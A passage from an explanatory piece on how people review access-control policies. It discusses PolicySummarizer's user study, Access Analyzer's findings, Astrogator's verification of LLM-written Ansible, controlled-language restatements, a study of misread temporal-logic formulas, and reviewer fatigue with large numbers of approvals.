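Reading becomes harder when rules interact. A musician's storage policy might let everyone read every file, and then deny everyone all files except the songs and lyrics of one album. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, use this example to introduce PolicySummarizer, which describes what such a policy allows in four steps:

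1. It translates the policy into a formula and builds a finite-state automaton from it. The automaton reads a file name one character at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts the name if it finishes in an accepting state. It accepts exactly the names that the policy makes accessible.
2. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a kind of text pattern. The pattern is exact, but for the musician's policy it has more than 4,000 characters.
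3. A language model shortens the pattern. For the musician, the short version covers only the song files in one folder and the lyrics files in another.
4. PolicySummarizer counts the names, up to a maximum length, that match both patterns, and divides by the number that match at least one. If the result is below a threshold that the user sets, it discards the short pattern and returns the long one.

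If the long pattern covered ten names, and the short one covered nine of those and two others, they would share nine of twelve names, a similarity of 0.75. Vatsa and colleagues took the best of five attempts for each of 546 AWS policies. The short pattern matched the policy exactly in 497 cases and had almost nothing in common with it in 27. Counting the names catches the bad short patterns, but the user is then left with the long one, which is too long to read.

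With a similarity threshold just below 1, a serious omission can go undetected. Suppose a policy allows any file in a `reports` folder and one payroll file. With names of up to 100 characters, there are so many possible reports that leaving out the payroll file barely changes the similarity. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1 where security matters most.

### What the user study measured

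Vatsa and colleagues tested PolicySummarizer on 41 volunteers from their professional networks, a mix of graduate students and current or former software engineers. On average, the participants rated their experience with AWS at about 3 out of 5. They completed two tasks:

- **Audit.** The policy contained several narrow statements as decoys and one broad statement that opened all storage folders. Participants listed everything it made accessible and named one accessible path outside the `reports` folder.
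- **Change review.** Participants compared two policies with different wording and listed the paths that had become accessible and those that had stopped being accessible. The policies were equivalent, so the correct answer was "none" both times.

| Question | Correct from the policy text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything accessible | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name a path outside `reports` | 70.7% | 85.4% |
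| List added paths | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List removed paths | 39.0% | 92.7% |

Everyone worked from the policy text first and then repeated the same task with the tool, so some of the improvement may come from practice. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues used the second question, where the gain was too small to be statistically significant. They assumed that practice explained all of that gain, which would mean that half of the people who got an answer wrong corrected it on a second try.

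At that rate, practice alone would raise the number of people who answered correctly about removed paths from 16 to 28.5, compared with 38 who did so with the tool. The tool would still have helped, but practice would account for more than half of the increase from 39% to 93%.

The change review also suited the tool unusually well, because its output showed that nothing had changed, which participants without it had to work out themselves. Vatsa and colleagues note that a plain equivalence check would have given the same answer. Participants were not asked whether a policy matched what an organisation wanted. The study therefore shows that summaries help people understand a policy's effect, which they need to do before they can notice that the policy is wrong.

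PolicySummarizer currently describes only resources, such as files. Its summaries of policies A and B would be the same, because both policies let a manager pay any invoice in some circumstances. Vatsa and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to users, actions and conditions, since the automaton already contains them.

### Findings for the owner to approve

IAM Access Analyzer, the AWS service that also drafts policies from logs, breaks its summary of who has access into separate findings for the owner to judge. Customers could already test a policy with Zelkova, but they had to know which property mattered and state it formally. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020), Backes, Berrueco and colleagues replace the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". In *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, Gacek explains that the service first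 finds security properties, and customers then say which ones they intended.

Backes and colleagues explain the method with a policy of three statements:

- Allow requests from network a or network b.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network b unless they come from organisation 1.

The policy names two networks and two organisations. Adding "any other" to each gives nine combinations:

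| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network a** | allow | allow | allow |
| **Network b** | allow | deny | deny |
| **Any other** | deny | allow | deny |

A list of the five allowed combinations would be accurate but longer than necessary. The algorithm starts with the broadest description, "anyone from anywhere", and keeps a description only if it covers some allowed request that no narrower description covers. It drops "anyone from anywhere" because the policy denies requests from other networks and other organisations.

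The algorithm then tries each network and organisation separately. Network a passes because even unnamed organisations have access from there, and organisation 2 passes because it has access from unnamed networks. Network b and organisation 1 fail, so the algorithm combines them. It reports three findings: network a, organisation 2, and organisation 1 on network b.

The owner archives the findings that describe intended access. For any other finding, the service links to the policy so that the owner can correct it, and it repeats the analysis after every change. Each allowed request falls under at least one finding, so an owner who has judged every finding safe has covered every request the policy allows. But a finding can also include requests that the policy denies, so an owner might object to access that nobody has. For example, the finding "Organisation 2" includes that organisation's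 requests from network b, which the policy denies.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complex policies in use at AWS. For 64% of them, the method produced at most a fifth of the possible findings. The researchers measured the number of findings and the time taken to compute them, but not how well owners judged them.

The same method would produce two findings for each payment policy:

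| Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|
| managers, in business hours, approved invoice | managers, in business hours, approved invoice |
| managers, in business hours, on the corporate network | managers, on the corporate network |

Policy B's second finding covers the midnight payment, but the director would have to notice that a condition is missing, just as when reading the Cedar code. The wording "managers, on the corporate network, at any hour, whether or not the invoice is approved" would make the mistake much easier to see. Payments that the policy wrongly denies are even harder to notice, because they appear in no finding.

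### Confirming a restatement

People can also confirm a restatement in controlled language, which resembles ordinary English but gives every phrase one exact meaning. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes Astrogator, a system designed around this idea. It checks AI-written programs in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers.

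One of their examples is the instruction to copy a file from `/path/a` to `/path/b`. This could mean copying within the remote computer, from the controlling computer to the remote one, or in the opposite direction. Councilman and colleagues meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six language models they tried wrote programs that copied from the controlling computer. Astrogator's formal queries make the direction explicit:

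```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

In the planned system, a language model would write the query, the user would confirm it, and Astrogator would verify the program against it. Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can confirm the query, because nobody else knows the intent. The query should therefore not require specialist knowledge. It can read "install numpy", for example, and a database supplies the right package name for each operating system. By that standard, a restatement of the payment policy should specify whether "corporate network" includes employees who connect from home.

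Astrogator accepted 83% of 334 correct programs and rejected 92% of 926 faulty ones. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries for this test themselves, so the results measure the verifier but don't show whether users would notice a wrong query. Most of the faulty programs it accepted would have satisfied the query under extra assumptions that did not hold on the test machines. Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to confirm, but the evaluation did not include this step.

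*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) proposes something similar for statements about time. Its framework turns generated formulas back into precise English so people can correct them without reading the formal notation.

For the payment policy, a useful restatement would go through the cases one by one. Zhou and colleagues use this form in their published requirement, which includes the sentence "Outside business hours, every request to issue a payment must be denied." For policy B, the list would be:

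- Anyone who is not a finance manager: deny.
- Managers in business hours, off the network: allow if the invoice is approved.
- Managers in business hours, on the network: allow.
- Managers outside business hours, off the network: deny.
- Managers outside business hours, on the network: allow.

The director's question is easy to see in the last line. A program could produce such a list by fixed rules, without a language model. But each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of cases, so ten conditions could require 1,024 lines.

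### How often trained people misread formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time. The idea came from a research talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic.

The surveys covered 57 students, then 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and finally 11 more students. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. The table shows the share of wrong answers. For the sequence questions, it counts only wrong answers that revealed a misconception, so the full error rate may be somewhat higher.

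| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a sequence of events | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The formula "red until green", for a panel of coloured lights, requires the green light to come on eventually. Many participants wrongly thought it would also hold if the red light stayed on forever, and others wrongly thought the red light had to go off when the green one came on. Participants also misread statements about the first moment as applying at all times.

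English keywords did not prevent such mistakes. In one version of the notation, `after` means "in the next state". Greenman and colleagues found that this word misled students, and their results suggest that renaming it `next_state` helped.

These rates probably overstate everyday errors, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round. The findings also apply more directly to Dogwood's temporal rules than to Cedar's rules, which are not temporal. Participants made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, and fewer still when judging concrete sequences. That is a reason to show people examples as well as a restatement, although the yes-or-no questions about sequences were also easier to answer correctly by guessing.

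### When there are many approvals

Reviewing a large policy can require far more decisions than participants made in any of these studies. AutoCedar's reviewer, for example, has to approve every schema declaration and every condition separately. In the PolicySummarizer study, participants took about three minutes on average to review one change using the policy text, and under two minutes using the summary. At that pace, a hundred changes would take about five hours with the text and about three with the summaries.

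Reviewers may well tire over such a series, but these studies do not measure how much their accuracy would fall. Vatsa and colleagues caution that a small study of AutoCedar cannot show how engineers would review its output under pressure to deploy. They also cite a survey by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-written code before it ships. This suggests that people skip reviews, but not that they skip them because the reviews are long.

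Careless approval can also be hard to detect. If 2 of 100 conditions are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them unread makes the right decision 98 times. A company could test for this by planting a few faulty conditions and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

Some tools reduce the number of decisions reviewers must make by keeping earlier ones. When a reviewer corrects one sentence, AutoCedar keeps the approvals that the correction does not affect. Access Analyzer's users can archive findings and concentrate on the rest. But a mistaken approval also stays in place. If the director archived "managers, on the corporate network" without noticing the missing hours, the midnight payment might not be reviewed again until somebody changed the rule.
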